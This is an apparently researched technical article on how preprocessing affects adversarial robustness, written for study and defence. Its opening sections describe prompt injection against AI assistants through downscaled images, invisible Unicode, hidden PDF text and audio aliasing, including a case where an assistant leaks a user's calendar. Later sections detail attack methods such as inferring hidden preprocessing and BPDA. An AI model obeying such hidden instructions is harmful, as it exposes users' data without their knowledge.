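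Trail of Bits demonstrated the attack on several Google products, including Gemini's web interface, its command-line tool, Vertex AI Studio and Google Assistant, and on Genspark, another AI assistant. In one demonstration, a user uploaded a harmless-looking image and the assistant sent the user's calendar data to an outsider. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size image while the model received the smaller one, so looking at the screen would not have revealed the attack. The demonstrations show that such attacks work on real products, but the company gave no success rates.

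Trail of Bits made three recommendations:

- Avoid downscaling altogether and limit the dimensions of uploads.
- If the system transforms an image, show the user what the model will receive, including in command-line tools and programming interfaces.
- Require explicit confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action.

The company considers the third the strongest defence and advises against relying on the least vulnerable scaling algorithm. This advice is consistent with the evidence for area scaling, which keeps the smaller image close to what a person sees in the larger one but can't stop an assistant from obeying visible text that nobody noticed.

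Google's reply is known mainly from second-hand accounts. According to a market-news summary by AllMind AI, Google acknowledged the research but attributed the risk to users who switch off safeguards, not to the default configuration. The calendar demonstration depended on a permissive setting that approved every action in advance, but Trail of Bits describes this setting as the default in the outside service the user had connected. Both descriptions can be accurate, and a user who accepts one company's defaults may unknowingly weaken another's safeguards. A stricter setting would have given the user a chance to stop the theft, but the user still would not have seen the image that the model received.

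### Text, documents and sound

The same mismatch occurs in text. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes characters that screens do not display. A person sees an ordinary message, but the software also passes the hidden characters to the model. The security company FireTail tested several assistants for this weakness. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* lists Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok as affected, and ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude as resistant.

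TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* describes how hidden text in an email could reach Gemini when a user asks for a summary. Google declined to change this and classed the problem as social engineering, an attack that works by deceiving a person. A misleading summary may well deceive someone, but the reader cannot see the text that produced it. Deleting every invisible character would be too crude, because some have legitimate uses, such as joining the parts of an emoji.

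Documents pass through several such conversions. Vivian (2026), in *AI 黑魔法（10）*, a Taiwanese series on AI security, points out that a person reads a PDF as a finished page, while an application may extract only the text, without its colours or positions. Text that blends into the page's background then reaches the model as ordinary text. The application may also add the file name and other hidden data. Vivian reports that the 2026 risk list from OWASP, which publishes software-security guidance, now defines prompt injection to include images, sound, video and other inputs that users may not see.

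Resampling a recording to fewer measurements per second is the audio equivalent of shrinking an image. A recording can represent only frequencies up to half its sampling rate, so speech software that works with 16,000 samples per second can handle frequencies up to 8,000 Hz. If the software simply discards samples, frequencies above that limit turn into lower ones. A faint tone at 15,000 Hz, which many adults cannot hear, becomes an audible tone at 1,000 Hz. Engineers call this aliasing, and Quiring and colleagues describe image-scaling attacks as a deliberate form of it.

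The 2025 Black Hat Europe talk *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* extended the work on assistants to audio transformations and to dithering, which imitates missing colours with patterns of dots. The usual way to prevent aliasing in sound is to filter out frequencies too high for the new sampling rate before lowering the rate, much as area scaling averages out fine detail when shrinking an image.

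## Why do tests that skip the preprocessing give the wrong robustness figure?

An attacker who doesn't know how a pipeline shrinks images wastes most of each change on pixels that the model never receives. Researchers can make the same mistake if they test a pipeline with an attack that ignores its preprocessing. They may then miss adversarial examples and report a robust accuracy that is too high. If they instead skip the preprocessing and alter the model's input directly, they may count attacks that could never pass through the real pipeline and report a figure that is too low.

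### Changes that the model never receives

A preprocessing step t is invariant to a change δ in an input x if t(x + δ) = t(x). The model receives the same input either way, so its score doesn't change. Cropping is invariant to any change outside the crop, and nearest-neighbour resizing is invariant to any change in the pixels it skips. Rounding is invariant to changes that don't cross a rounding boundary. JPEG compression represents each small block of an image as a sum of wave patterns and rounds their strengths, so it discards changes too small to alter the rounded values.

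Cropping is the simplest case. Many image classifiers keep only the central 224×224 pixels of a 256×256 image, which removes 15,360 of 65,536 pixels, or 23%. If an attack spreads its changes evenly over the whole image, their total ℓ2 size must be 256/224, or 1.14, times the ℓ2 size of the change that reaches the model. Sitawarin and colleagues found that attacks that did not account for the crop needed changes 8% to 16% larger than attacks that left the border unchanged.

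Invariance also wastes queries. When a hard-label attacker averages random changes to estimate a direction, the parts that fall on the border don't affect the decisions and only add noise to the average. Rounding can make the queries useless, because if the starting image is already rounded and every random change is smaller than half a rounding step, the model receives the same image each time.

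### Attacks that allow for the preprocessing

Sitawarin and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 classifier using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and 5,000 queries per photograph. The table shows the average ℓ2 size of the changes found by HopSkipJump, the hard-label attack that Gao and colleagues used on resized images. Sitawarin's team tuned the attack's settings separately for each case. Without preprocessing, the average was 3.6.

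| Preprocessing step | Attack unaware of the step | Attack aware of the step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop, 256 to 224 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Nearest-neighbour resize, 1,024 to 224 | 16.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| Bilinear resize, 1,024 to 224 | 25.5 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 5.0 | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 | 6.1 |

The paper's best-known figure is that a single preprocessing step can make hard-label attacks up to seven times less effective. That figure comes from nearest-neighbour resizing, which raised the average change from 3.7 to 28.5 when the attack used its default settings. Tuning the unaware attack lowered the average to 16.5, so almost half of the apparent protection came from poor settings. More queries did not remove the remaining protection. With another attack, QEBA, the unaware version needed changes about 4.5 to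 4.8 times as large at every query limit from 500 to 50,000.

For cropping and resizing, the aware attacker can avoid the step during the search. The pipeline accepts images of any size and leaves a 224×224 image as it is. The attacker therefore shrinks the photograph first, runs an ordinary attack on the small version, and then calculates the smallest change to the full-size photograph that produces the same small image. Resizing multiplies the pixels by a fixed matrix M, so this smallest change has an exact formula:

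δ = M⁺(adversarial small image − original small image)

Here M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M, which gives the solution with the smallest ℓ2 size. With nearest-neighbour resizing, M⁺ copies each altered pixel back to the position it came from, so the ℓ2 size stays the same. Bilinear resizing averages four pixels. If their weights are equal, raising the output by 0.1 means raising all four by 0.1, an ℓ2 change of 0.2. This is why the aware attack needed 6.0 for bilinear resizing but only 3.7 for nearest-neighbour.

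The attacker can't avoid rounding in this way, because the pipeline rounds every image it receives. Instead, the attack estimates a direction by averaging the differences that remain after preprocessing, t(x + u) − t(x), rather than the random changes u that it added. Suppose the pipeline rounds to the nearest tenth and a pixel is at 0.26. Raising it to 0.28 leaves the rounded value at 0.3, so the attack records a change of 0. Lowering it to 0.24 changes the rounded value to 0.2, so the attack records −0.1. The attack then uses a smooth approximation of the rounding to translate the estimated direction back to the raw image. The same method works for JPEG compression.

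For JPEG compression, the unaware test gets even the direction of the effect wrong. In that test, compression appears to make attacks 2.6 times harder than on the model alone (9.2 against 3.6), but the aware attack shows that compression makes them easier (1.5 against 3.6). Rounding to 4 bits produces the same reversal. A small change that crosses a rounding boundary becomes a larger change in the model's input, as it did for image B.

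For resizing, the comparison with the model alone depends on how one measures the change. Gao and colleagues divided the ℓ2 size by the scaling ratio, here 4.57. By that measure, the unaware attack needs a change of 3.6, the same as on the model alone, and the aware attack needs only 0.8. With or without this division, the unaware test overstates the necessary change by a factor of 4.5.

A test that accounts for the preprocessing can still overstate robustness if the attack is badly tuned. Against JPEG compression, the preprocessing-aware attack needed an average change of 22.2 with its default settings and 1.5 with the best ones. A tester who modelled the compression perfectly but kept the defaults would have overstated the necessary change about fifteenfold.

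Knowing the preprocessing also helped the attack less against longer pipelines, which are common in practice. Sitawarin and colleagues tested this with QEBA, which had to produce a particular wrong class and so needed larger changes. For nearest-neighbour resizing alone, knowing the step reduced the average change from 90.5 to 19.4. For a pipeline that resized, cropped and rounded to 8 bits, it reduced the change only from 122.4 to 97.9. Against one neural network that compresses images, it made almost no difference (78.6 against 75.8). The results don't show whether these steps give some real protection or the attack is still too weak.

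Face recognition pipelines are even longer, because the software has to find and prepare a face before comparing it with others. Croft, Du and Joseph (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, observed that attackers without access to the system often overlook this preparation. The preparation weakened attacks even in a white-box setting, because the added noise unintentionally affected the face-detection model. Attacks designed to work across different kinds of preprocessing transferred up to 27% better.

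### Working out hidden preprocessing

An operator might hope that attackers will never learn which steps a pipeline uses. Sitawarin and colleagues showed that an attacker can usually find out by guessing a step and checking the guess. Suppose the attacker suspects a centre crop to 224×224 pixels:

1. The attacker finds two images that get different labels although they differ in only one pixel, by one grey level. This takes about 40 queries.
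2. The attacker alters both images only in ways that the suspected step would discard. Here, that means changing only the border.
3. The attacker submits the altered images. If the guess is right, the model receives exactly the same inputs as before, so the labels must still differ.
4. If the guess is wrong, some of the changes may reach the model. The two images are so close to the decision boundary that even a small change will probably give both the same label.

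A wrong guess can pass the test once by luck, so the attacker repeats the test with new alterations until a lucky pass every time is unlikely. For crops, each result also shows whether to try a smaller or larger size, so the attacker can narrow the range quickly. If the real crop is 200×200, a guess of 224×224 passes because the altered border lies outside both, while a guess of 180×180 will probably fail.

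The researchers tried this on ten public ImageNet classifiers from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, and could check most answers against published settings. Identifying the crop took 52 queries on average, and the JPEG quality took 70. Finding the resizing method and output size took 632 queries when the attacker considered every size from 200 to 800 pixels, but only 49 with just the common sizes. The attacker needs to identify the preprocessing only once and can then attack any number of images, each of which took 5,000 queries in the main experiments. Keeping ordinary preprocessing secret therefore adds little protection.

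The method works only if the attacker's list of guesses includes the real step and the attacker can construct different images that the guessed step would make identical. Such images are easy to construct for common image operations. Sitawarin and colleagues also assume that applying a step twice has the same effect as applying it once. Random preprocessing would complicate the test, because labels could change even when the guess was right.

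### Attacks that the real pipeline would undo

Tests can also make a pipeline look weaker than it is. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues, 2026) studies a neural network that helps operators align bent crystals in CERN's Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. The crystals steer stray particles into an absorber, but only when each crystal is at a precise angle. As a crystal rotates, two monitors record beam losses. The network classifies a short window of these two signals as correct alignment, a weaker effect that occurs at other angles, or neither. Because the concern is noise rather than sabotage, the "attack" is a search for the most damaging noise that the sensors could plausibly produce.

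For each signal, the preprocessing subtracts the current window's mean and divides by the window's standard deviation. It then adds zeros at the start to bring the window to 630 samples.

An attack on the network's input can make changes that sensor noise can't. For example, it might change the network's answer by raising every value in a normalised signal by 0.1. Adding a constant to the raw signal would not have the same effect, because the preprocessing subtracts the mean, which would rise by the same constant. The attack might also alter the zeros that the preprocessing adds, which contain no sensor noise.

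Fink and colleagues ran PGD on 296 test windows, with and without these constraints. The noise had one part common to both signals, limited to 10% of each signal's standard deviation, and a separate part for each signal, limited to 2%. They then passed every altered signal through the full pipeline and counted only those that stayed within the noise limits and still changed the answer. The table gives robust accuracy with ART, one of the two attack libraries they used.

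| Preprocessing included in the attack | Reported by the library | After checking in the full pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 83.8% | 83.8% |
| Mean and standard deviation kept fixed | 77.7% | 86.8% |
| Added zeros open to change | 71.6% | 91.9% |

Across both libraries, the tests that left out part of the preprocessing gave robust accuracy figures 9 to 23 percentage points lower than the check. Many of the altered inputs were inadmissible or stopped working in the real pipeline. A cruder test, which attacked the normalised values directly and also did not account for the structure of the noise, gave a robust accuracy of 9.5%.

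The checked figures are too high because checking removes false successes but can't find the real adversarial examples that the attack missed while searching among impossible inputs. The attack that included all the preprocessing reduced robust accuracy to 83.8% with ART and to 79.4% with the other library, Foolbox. A tester who ignored the added zeros would have reported 71.6% before checking and 91.9% afterwards, when the correct figure is at most 79.4%.

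### Budgets in the wrong units

Image pipelines usually normalise with a fixed mean and standard deviation, so converting a budget is simple but easily forgotten. Researchers often state budgets in pixel values. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026), for example, gives its medium ℓ∞ budget as 8/255, or about 0.031.

Suppose a pipeline divides pixel values by 0.229, a standard deviation commonly used for the red channel of ImageNet photographs. A change of 0.0314 (8/255) in the raw pixel becomes a change of 0.0314/0.229, or 0.137, in the model's input. A tester who applies the 0.0314 budget to the normalised input instead allows a raw change of only 0.0314 × 0.229, or 0.0072. This is about 1.8/255, less than a quarter of the intended budget.

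An error of this size can reverse a conclusion. The least robust of Li and colleagues' hardened malware detectors resisted most PGD attacks with a budget of 2/255 but none with 8/255. If that detector had normalised its inputs with a standard deviation of 0.229, a tester who forgot to convert the budget could have reported substantial robustness at 8/255 when there was none. The opposite mistake, applying the converted budget of 0.137 to raw pixels, would allow changes of about 35 grey levels and make almost any model look weak.

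The tester must also convert the range of valid pixel values. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026) defines the budget on the raw image, converts it when the model takes normalised inputs, and limits each value to the range from (0 − μ)/σ to (1 − μ)/σ, where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. With a mean of 0.485 and a standard deviation of 0.229, valid inputs run from −2.12 to 2.25. If a tester mistakenly limited them to between 0 and 1, every pixel darker than 0.485 would become mid-grey, which would change many images far more than the budget permits.

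In the collimator pipeline, the conversion factor varies from window to window because the standard deviation does. Fink and colleagues therefore set a separate noise limit for each signal, as a fraction of its standard deviation in the original window.

### Saving the altered image

Someone who uploads an altered photograph must first save it as a file. Common image formats store colour values as whole numbers, but most attacks produce fractional ones. If an attack changes a pixel's value from 120 to 120.4, ordinary rounding returns it to 120 when the image is saved.

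The effect of rounding depends on the attack. FGSM with a budget of 8/255 moves each pixel by eight whole grey levels, unless it reaches black or white first, so there is nothing to round. Attacks that look for the smallest possible change are more vulnerable to rounding. In tests by He and colleagues, the average attack on an undefended CIFAR10 model had an ℓ2 size of 0.214, equivalent to about one grey level per value. Rounding all 3,072 values typically introduces an error with an ℓ2 size of about 0.063, nearly 30% of the size of the attack. The altered image may be only just across the decision boundary, so an error of that size could move it back.

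*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) acknowledged this problem but found that rounding degraded its attacks only slightly. When necessary, a search that changed one pixel at a time always restored them. The paper counted an attack as successful only if it still worked after rounding.

Many later researchers were less careful. In *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) analysed 35 attack methods and concluded that rounding affected 29 of them. They also tested 20 publicly available attack tools, and 14 succeeded less often when pixel values were rounded to whole numbers. The success rates of eight tools fell by more than 50 percentage points, and in the worst cases the rate could fall from 100% to 10%. FGSM was the only affected tool whose settings could avoid the problem, which is expected because it can change pixels by whole grey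 levels.

A test that counts unrounded images may therefore understate a pipeline's robustness to uploaded files. But a test that rounds those images and counts failed attacks as robustness can overstate it, because other whole-number images may still fool the model. Bu and colleagues designed an attack that uses the model's class probabilities to search only among whole-number images, and it succeeded almost every time.

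A tester can also keep an existing attack and change how its pixel values are rounded. *DMS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the gradient to decide whether to round each pixel up or down. If a brighter pixel helps the attack, 120.4 becomes 121 instead of 120. In tests with ten models and fourteen attacks, this method preserved more of the attacks' success than rounding to the nearest whole number, always rounding up or always rounding down. This rounding can make the total change to the image larger, so a tester with an ℓ2 budget has to measure the change after rounding.

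## Does the way data are prepared for training change how robust the model becomes?

Before training a model, engineers may adjust the contrast of the training photographs, choose which words a spam filter counts, or reduce an app to a list of yes-or-no features. These choices affect both the weights the model learns and the inputs it later receives, so they can change how large an attack the model withstands, even if its accuracy on unaltered inputs barely differs.

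### The same pictures with different contrast

Adversarial training produces much higher robust accuracy on MNIST digits than on CIFAR10 photographs, even when the attacker has a larger budget on the digits. An obvious explanation is that photographs are harder to classify. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, investigated another difference: most MNIST pixels are nearly black or white, while CIFAR10 pixels take many values in between. They made CIFAR10 more like MNIST by applying this formula to every pixel value x:

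x̂ = ½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p)

At p = 2 the image stays the same. Higher values of p push each pixel towards the nearer of 0 and 1, and at p = ∞ every pixel is 0 or 1. A pixel at 0.60 moves to 0.72 at p = 4 and to 0.91 at p = 16. For each version of the dataset, the researchers trained new networks with and without adversarial training. They then attacked each network with PGD on images from the same version, with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

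| Saturation p | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| 2 (original) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| ∞ | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

As p increased from 2 to 16, the accuracy of ordinary networks fell by only 2 percentage points, but the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks rose by 36. Blurring the edges of MNIST digits lowered robust accuracy instead. With the strongest blur, ordinary accuracy fell only from 99.3% to 99.0%, but robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.3 fell from 95.1% to 83.1%.

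These experiments kept the labels and the training method the same, so the change in pixel values caused the change in measured robustness. However, PGD might simply have searched less well on the high-contrast images. A separate test on MNIST makes that unlikely to be the whole explanation. Ding and colleagues used a training method that comes with a mathematical guarantee and proved a robust accuracy of 97% on digits rounded to pure black and white. The same method guaranteed only about 62% on the original digits, although the true robust accuracy could be much higher.

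Their theoretical argument starts from reversible transformations. A classifier can undo such a transformation before it decides, so the lowest achievable error on unaltered inputs stays the same. But the distances between inputs change, which changes how much damage an attacker can do with a fixed budget. In one of their examples, pixel values are random and the label depends on whether the first pixel is brighter than 0.5. With 784 pixels and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, an attacker can flip the label only when that pixel is within 0.1 of the boundary, as it is in 20% of images. A reversible transformation can rearrange the images so that the label depends instead on whether their average brightness exceeds 0.5. More than 96% of images then become vulnerable, because the average of so many random pixels is almost always close to 0.5 and the attacker can shift all of them at once.

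The reason saturation helps real networks is less clear. At p = ∞ the reason is simple. A change of 8/255 can't push a pixel from 0 or 1 past 0.5, so a network that learns to round its input recovers the original image. But robust accuracy had already risen by 21 points at p = 4, where many pixels still have intermediate values.

Ding and colleagues tested two other explanations. The first is that saturated pixels sit near the limits of the valid range, which reduces the number of images the attacker is permitted to use by a factor of nearly 2 to the power of 3,000. But robust accuracy hardly changed when the researchers let PGD go outside the valid range. The second is that saturation moves the classes further apart, and this distance correlated with robust accuracy across the datasets. To check whether distance alone explained the effect, they reduced the contrast of black-and-white digits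 until the classes were as close together as in a blurred version. Robust accuracy was still 98.6% on these digits, against 91.3% on the blurred ones, so distance between classes may contribute but can't account for the difference alone.

Ding and colleagues' results don't show that increasing the contrast of uploaded photographs would protect a classifier, because their attack budget applied to images that were already saturated. An attacker who uploads a photograph alters it before saturation. At p = 16, saturation changes a raw pixel of 0.51 to 0.81. If the attacker first darkens that pixel by 8/255, saturation changes it to 0.16 instead. The model's input then differs by more than 0.6, about twenty times the budget in the experiment.

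The results are more useful as a warning about comparing the robustness of models trained on differently prepared data. When Ding and colleagues brightened or darkened CIFAR10 images with gamma correction, a standard exposure adjustment, ordinary accuracy stayed almost constant, but robust accuracy after adversarial training varied widely. Reducing Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, to outlines cut ordinary accuracy from 92.7% to 88.3% and raised robust accuracy from 65.3% to 86.6%. A company that changes its cameras or exposure settings and retrains could therefore get a much less robust model without noticing it in ordinary tests.

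### Fewer features, fewer changes

Feature selection is the choice of which measurements a model receives. The training emails for a spam filter might contain 20,000 different words, of which the filter uses a few hundred. Using fewer words makes the filter faster and often reduces accuracy only slightly, because many words carry the same information. But the redundant words are useful under attack, because the spammer has to disguise them too.

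Suppose a linear filter looks for ten words, each with a weight of 0.1, and flags emails that score at least 0.5. An email with all ten words scores 1, and a spammer has to misspell six of them to evade the filter, because misspelling five only lowers the score to 0.5. A filter that uses only three of the words, each with a weight of one third, also gives the email a score of 1, but the spammer only has to misspell two of them, which lowers the score to 0.33. If all spam contained the ten words and no legitimate email contained any, both filters would be perfectly accurate on unaltered mail.

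Uneven weights can make a large feature set just as fragile. If one of the ten words had a weight of 0.55 and the others 0.05 each, misspelling that one word would get an email past the filter. Some researchers therefore proposed the evenness of a filter's weights as a quick measure of its robustness. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, tested this measure on 200 linear classifiers and found almost no correlation between evenness and the average number of changes needed for evasion. They suggest that the measure fails because it leaves out the data. For example, an email that contains only six of ten equally weighted words scores 0.6 and passes after two misspellings, as it would with the three-word filter. The arithmetic explains how dropping features can make evasion easier, but an operator can't judge a real filter's robustness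 from its weights alone.

Dropping features can also help. *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection* (2018) proposes this as a defence and focuses on Lasso, a training method that penalises the sum of the absolute weights and sets many of them to zero. As the earlier formula for linear models implies, a smaller sum can make evasion harder for an attacker who changes every feature slightly, but it may not help against a spammer who changes a few words completely. The comparison also depends on whether changes are counted as a percentage or as a number of words. The spammer in the example had to alter six words (60%) to evade the ten-word filter and two (67%) to evade the three-word filter. The smaller filter looks slightly stronger as a percentage, but it is easier to evade in practice because the spammer has fewer words to disguise.

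### Choosing features with the attacker in mind

Zhang and colleagues added robustness to the selection itself. Ordinary methods look for the set of features θ that gives the highest accuracy G(θ). Theirs maximises

G(θ) + λS(θ)

where S(θ) is the average number of changes an attacker needs and λ sets how much that counts. The method adds or removes one feature at a time. For every candidate set it trains a classifier, attacks it to estimate S, and keeps the set with the best total.

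The spam test compared adversary-aware word selection with ordinary selection, choosing sets of 100 to 400 words from an initial 500. The threshold gave a 1% false positive rate throughout, so a looser threshold could not explain any gain. Without an attack, the difference in detection was not statistically significant. When the attacker could change up to 20 words, the adversary-aware filter detected significantly more spam, whether the attacker knew the filter exactly or had trained a substitute on 500 emails. But with 20 changes, even the attacker with a substitute could still evade detection almost every time if they knew which words the filter used.

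For malicious PDFs, the features were counts of 114 keywords, and the attacker could add up to 50 keywords but remove none. The adversary-aware method detected more altered files on average, but results varied so much between runs that few differences were significant against an attacker with full knowledge. Against an attacker with a substitute, its advantage was significant for sets of 23, 46 and 68 keywords once the attacker could add more than about three keywords.

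The PDF test also suggests that the method worked because it mainly selected keywords that were more common in malicious files. If malicious files typically contain a keyword ten times and harmless files never do, an attacker who can't delete anything can't hide it. But the attacker can add a keyword that is typical of harmless files. Engineers could favor keywords typical of malicious files without simulating attacks, an approach Zhang and colleagues suggest as future work.

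### Compact features and adversarial training

The number of features also affects how well adversarial training works. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Pierazzi and colleagues (2024) used a framework called Rubik to train more than 1,000 Android malware detectors, which were linear classifiers, decision trees and deep neural networks. The detectors used either DREBIN's 10,000 yes-or-no features, most of them absent from any given app, or RAMDA's 379 features, which were present much more often.

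To compare models that started from different levels, they calculated how much of the possible improvement adversarial training achieved:

relative gain = (robust accuracy after − robust accuracy before) / (100% − robust accuracy before)

A rise from 20% to 60% is a relative gain of 50%, as is a rise from 50% to 75%, because each closes half the gap to 100%. In one comparison, the researchers hardened neural networks at 20 different training budgets and attacked them with full knowledge of the model. The relative gain exceeded 50% for 17 of the 20 networks with RAMDA and for 12 with DREBIN.

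This doesn't contradict the spam example, because the relative gain measures improvement from training, not the number of changes needed to evade an ordinary filter. Bostani and colleagues argue that attacks during training can cover more of the weak spots in a smaller feature space. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of size, because RAMDA and DREBIN also differ in which app properties they record and how often those properties occur. A budget of 50 changes covers 13% of RAMDA's features and 0.5% of DREBIN's. A cleaner experiment would shrink one representation step by step.

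The compact features also reduce accuracy. Before hardening, the neural network's F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flagged apps that are malicious, was 88.9% with DREBIN and 82.8% with RAMDA. The linear model's scores were 86.1% and 71.3%.

Hardening the linear model by training it on PGD attacks reduced its F1 score to 72.6% with DREBIN, at a budget of 100 changes, and to 51.8% with RAMDA, at a budget of 25. After the same training, the neural network's F1 score was within about two points of its original value in both cases. A linear model has a single flat boundary, so moving it to catch altered malware also changes the decisions on many ordinary apps, whereas a neural network can bend its boundary where the attacks occur.

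The choice of features also affected whether protection carried over to a new attack. Bostani and colleagues hardened linear models with EvadeDroid, an attack that uses only the model's decisions and makes changes that a working app could contain, then tested them with a different attack that assumed full knowledge. Robustness was 31.7% with RAMDA features but 0.5% with DREBIN features. Small differences between individual models are less reliable, since one decision tree's robust accuracy went from 58.1% to 18.8% and back up to 49.2% as its training budget rose from 50 to 55 to 60 changes.

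Models trained on one collection of apps, APIGraph, were often more accurate and more robust than those trained on another, DREBIN20. Bostani and colleagues point to a clearer separation between malware and harmless apps in plots of APIGraph. Labelling may have contributed, because DREBIN20 counts an app as malware if at least 4 antivirus scanners flag it, while APIGraph requires 15, which probably excludes many borderline cases. But APIGraph is also about twice as large and covers more years, so the comparison can't establish that labelling caused the difference. Training the same model on one collection under both labelling rules would show how much the labels matter.

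### When every feature must be 0 or 1

Gradient attacks on yes-or-no features, such as whether an app requests a permission, produce fractions that the tester must convert to 0 or 1. Rounding pixel values can make a barely successful attack on an image fail, and the rounding steps for yes-or-no features are far larger relative to their range.

An attack might fool a detector by raising three absent features to 0.45, 0.40 and 0.10. Rounding to the nearest whole number sets all three back to 0, which undoes the attack. Random rounding adds each feature with a probability equal to its value, so it may add the least useful one and miss the others. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) instead sort the features by the size of the change, switch them fully one at a time, and stop as soon as the detector accepts the app.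 They applied the different rounding methods to the results of two existing attacks, σ-zero and Carlini–Wagner. The table shows how often the rounded attacks succeeded.

| Attack | Detector | Better of the two older rounding methods | Sorted rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | Undefended network | 94.9% | 100% |
| σ-zero | PAD-SMA | 69.9% | 79.6% |
| Carlini–Wagner | Undefended network | 49.5% | 100% |
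| Carlini–Wagner | PAD-SMA | 8.3% | 36.8% |

Only the rounding differs within each row, so it caused the difference in results. The older methods weakened Carlini–Wagner more because it spreads its effect over many small fractional changes, while σ-zero is designed to change as few features as possible.

PAD-SMA combines a malware classifier with a second model that looks for altered apps, and its developers used adversarial training on both. In earlier tests, it was more than 83% accurate against 15 gradient attacks that could change any number of features. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi then built σ-binary, an attack for yes-or-no features, which succeeded 94.56% of the time with no limit on changes. It succeeded 36% of the time with at most 10 changed features and 90% of the time with at most 50.

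Poor rounding explains only part of that reversal. Even with an older rounding method, σ-zero evaded PAD-SMA 69.9% of the time, whereas the earlier tests implied a maximum of 17%. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi also tuned each attack to each defence and ran it for 10,000 steps, and they criticise earlier evaluations for using few steps and fixed settings. The new attack's success rate was about 15 percentage points higher than the best that older attacks achieved with sorted rounding. It penalises each changed feature by about the same amount, however large the change, and searches both sides of the decision boundary for a solution that still works after rounding.

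The attacker's knowledge made an even larger difference. When σ-binary did not account for PAD-SMA's second model, it succeeded only 3.3% of the time. PAD-SMA's extra protection came with more than three times as many false alarms. It flagged 10.4% of unaltered harmless apps, compared with 3.1% for the undefended network.

All of these attacks changed lists of features rather than the apps themselves. Some of the changes might be impossible to make without breaking the malware, in which case a real attacker would succeed less often than the 94.56% suggests.

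## Why do many preprocessing defences look robust when they are not?

PAD-SMA, the malware detector in the previous section, resisted 15 gradient attacks but failed against one that researchers later built for yes-or-no features. Many image defences have failed in a similar way. Their preprocessing made the gradient useless to the attacks in the original tests, but adversarial examples still existed within the budget. This effect is called gradient masking, and it also made the rounded images A and B look equally safe when tested with PGD.

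*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) identifies three ways a defence can produce misleading gradients: operations without a usable gradient, randomness, and very deep computation. It also describes how attackers can overcome each one.

### Operations without a usable gradient

Rounding is the simplest example because it reduces the gradient to zero. JPEG compression includes rounding, so it causes the same problem. Other operations have a computable gradient, but following it doesn't lead to adversarial examples.

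Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) solves this by treating the two halves of a gradient calculation differently. In the forward pass, the attacker runs the real preprocessing t and computes the real score g(t(x)). In the backward pass, which works out how the score depends on each pixel, the attacker replaces t with a smooth stand-in. Most cleaning steps change an image only slightly, so the simplest stand-in is to pretend that t does nothing:

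∇ₓ g(t(x)) ≈ ∇g, evaluated at t(x)

If t changes the form of the input, the attacker needs a smooth function s that behaves roughly like t. The gradient is then

∇ₓ g(t(x)) ≈ J(x)ᵀ · ∇g, evaluated at t(x)

where J(x) is the table of slopes of s, one for each pair of output and input values.

A pipeline with two pixels shows how this works. The preprocessing rounds each pixel to the nearest 0.25, the threshold is 0, and the score is

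2t(x₁) − t(x₂) − 0.5

The input (0.6, 0.3) rounds to (0.5, 0.25) and scores 0.25, so the pipeline flags it. The pipeline's gradient at this input is zero, so a plain PGD test finds no attack and counts the input as safe from attack.

With BPDA, the gradient is (2, −1), so the attacker darkens the first pixel and brightens the second. A step of 0.25 gives (0.35, 0.55), which rounds to (0.25, 0.5) and scores −0.5. Five steps of 0.05 also work. The score starts at 0.25, and after each step it is 0.25, 0, 0, 0 and −0.5. The attack keeps moving even when the score doesn't change, because BPDA's stand-in for rounding gives the same direction at every step.

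The forward pass must still use the real rounding. An attacker who ignored rounding altogether would stop after a change of 0.134, at (0.466, 0.434), where the unrounded score is just below zero. But the real pipeline rounds that input to (0.5, 0.5), which scores exactly 0, and still flags it. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in in both passes made the attack many times less effective against one defence and useless against another.

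Rounding did make the attack on (0.6, 0.3) harder, since the attacker now needs a change of about 0.225 instead of 0.134. Other inputs become easier to attack:

| Input | Score with rounding | Change needed without rounding | Change needed with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.3) | 0.25 | 0.134 | 0.225 |
| (0.38, 0.12) | 0.5 | 0.047 | just over 0.005 |
| (0.38, 0.37) | 0.25 | none (already passes) | just over 0.005 |

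The first and last inputs have the same score and a gradient of zero, but changing the last input by 0.01, to (0.37, 0.38), is enough to make it pass. Without rounding, that input would have passed unaltered, so rounding improved the decision but left it very easy to reverse. For (0.38, 0.12), rounding is harmful because it cuts the required change to about a ninth. Rounding changes where the adversarial examples are but does not remove them, and neither the score nor the gradient shows which inputs have become vulnerable.

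### Randomness

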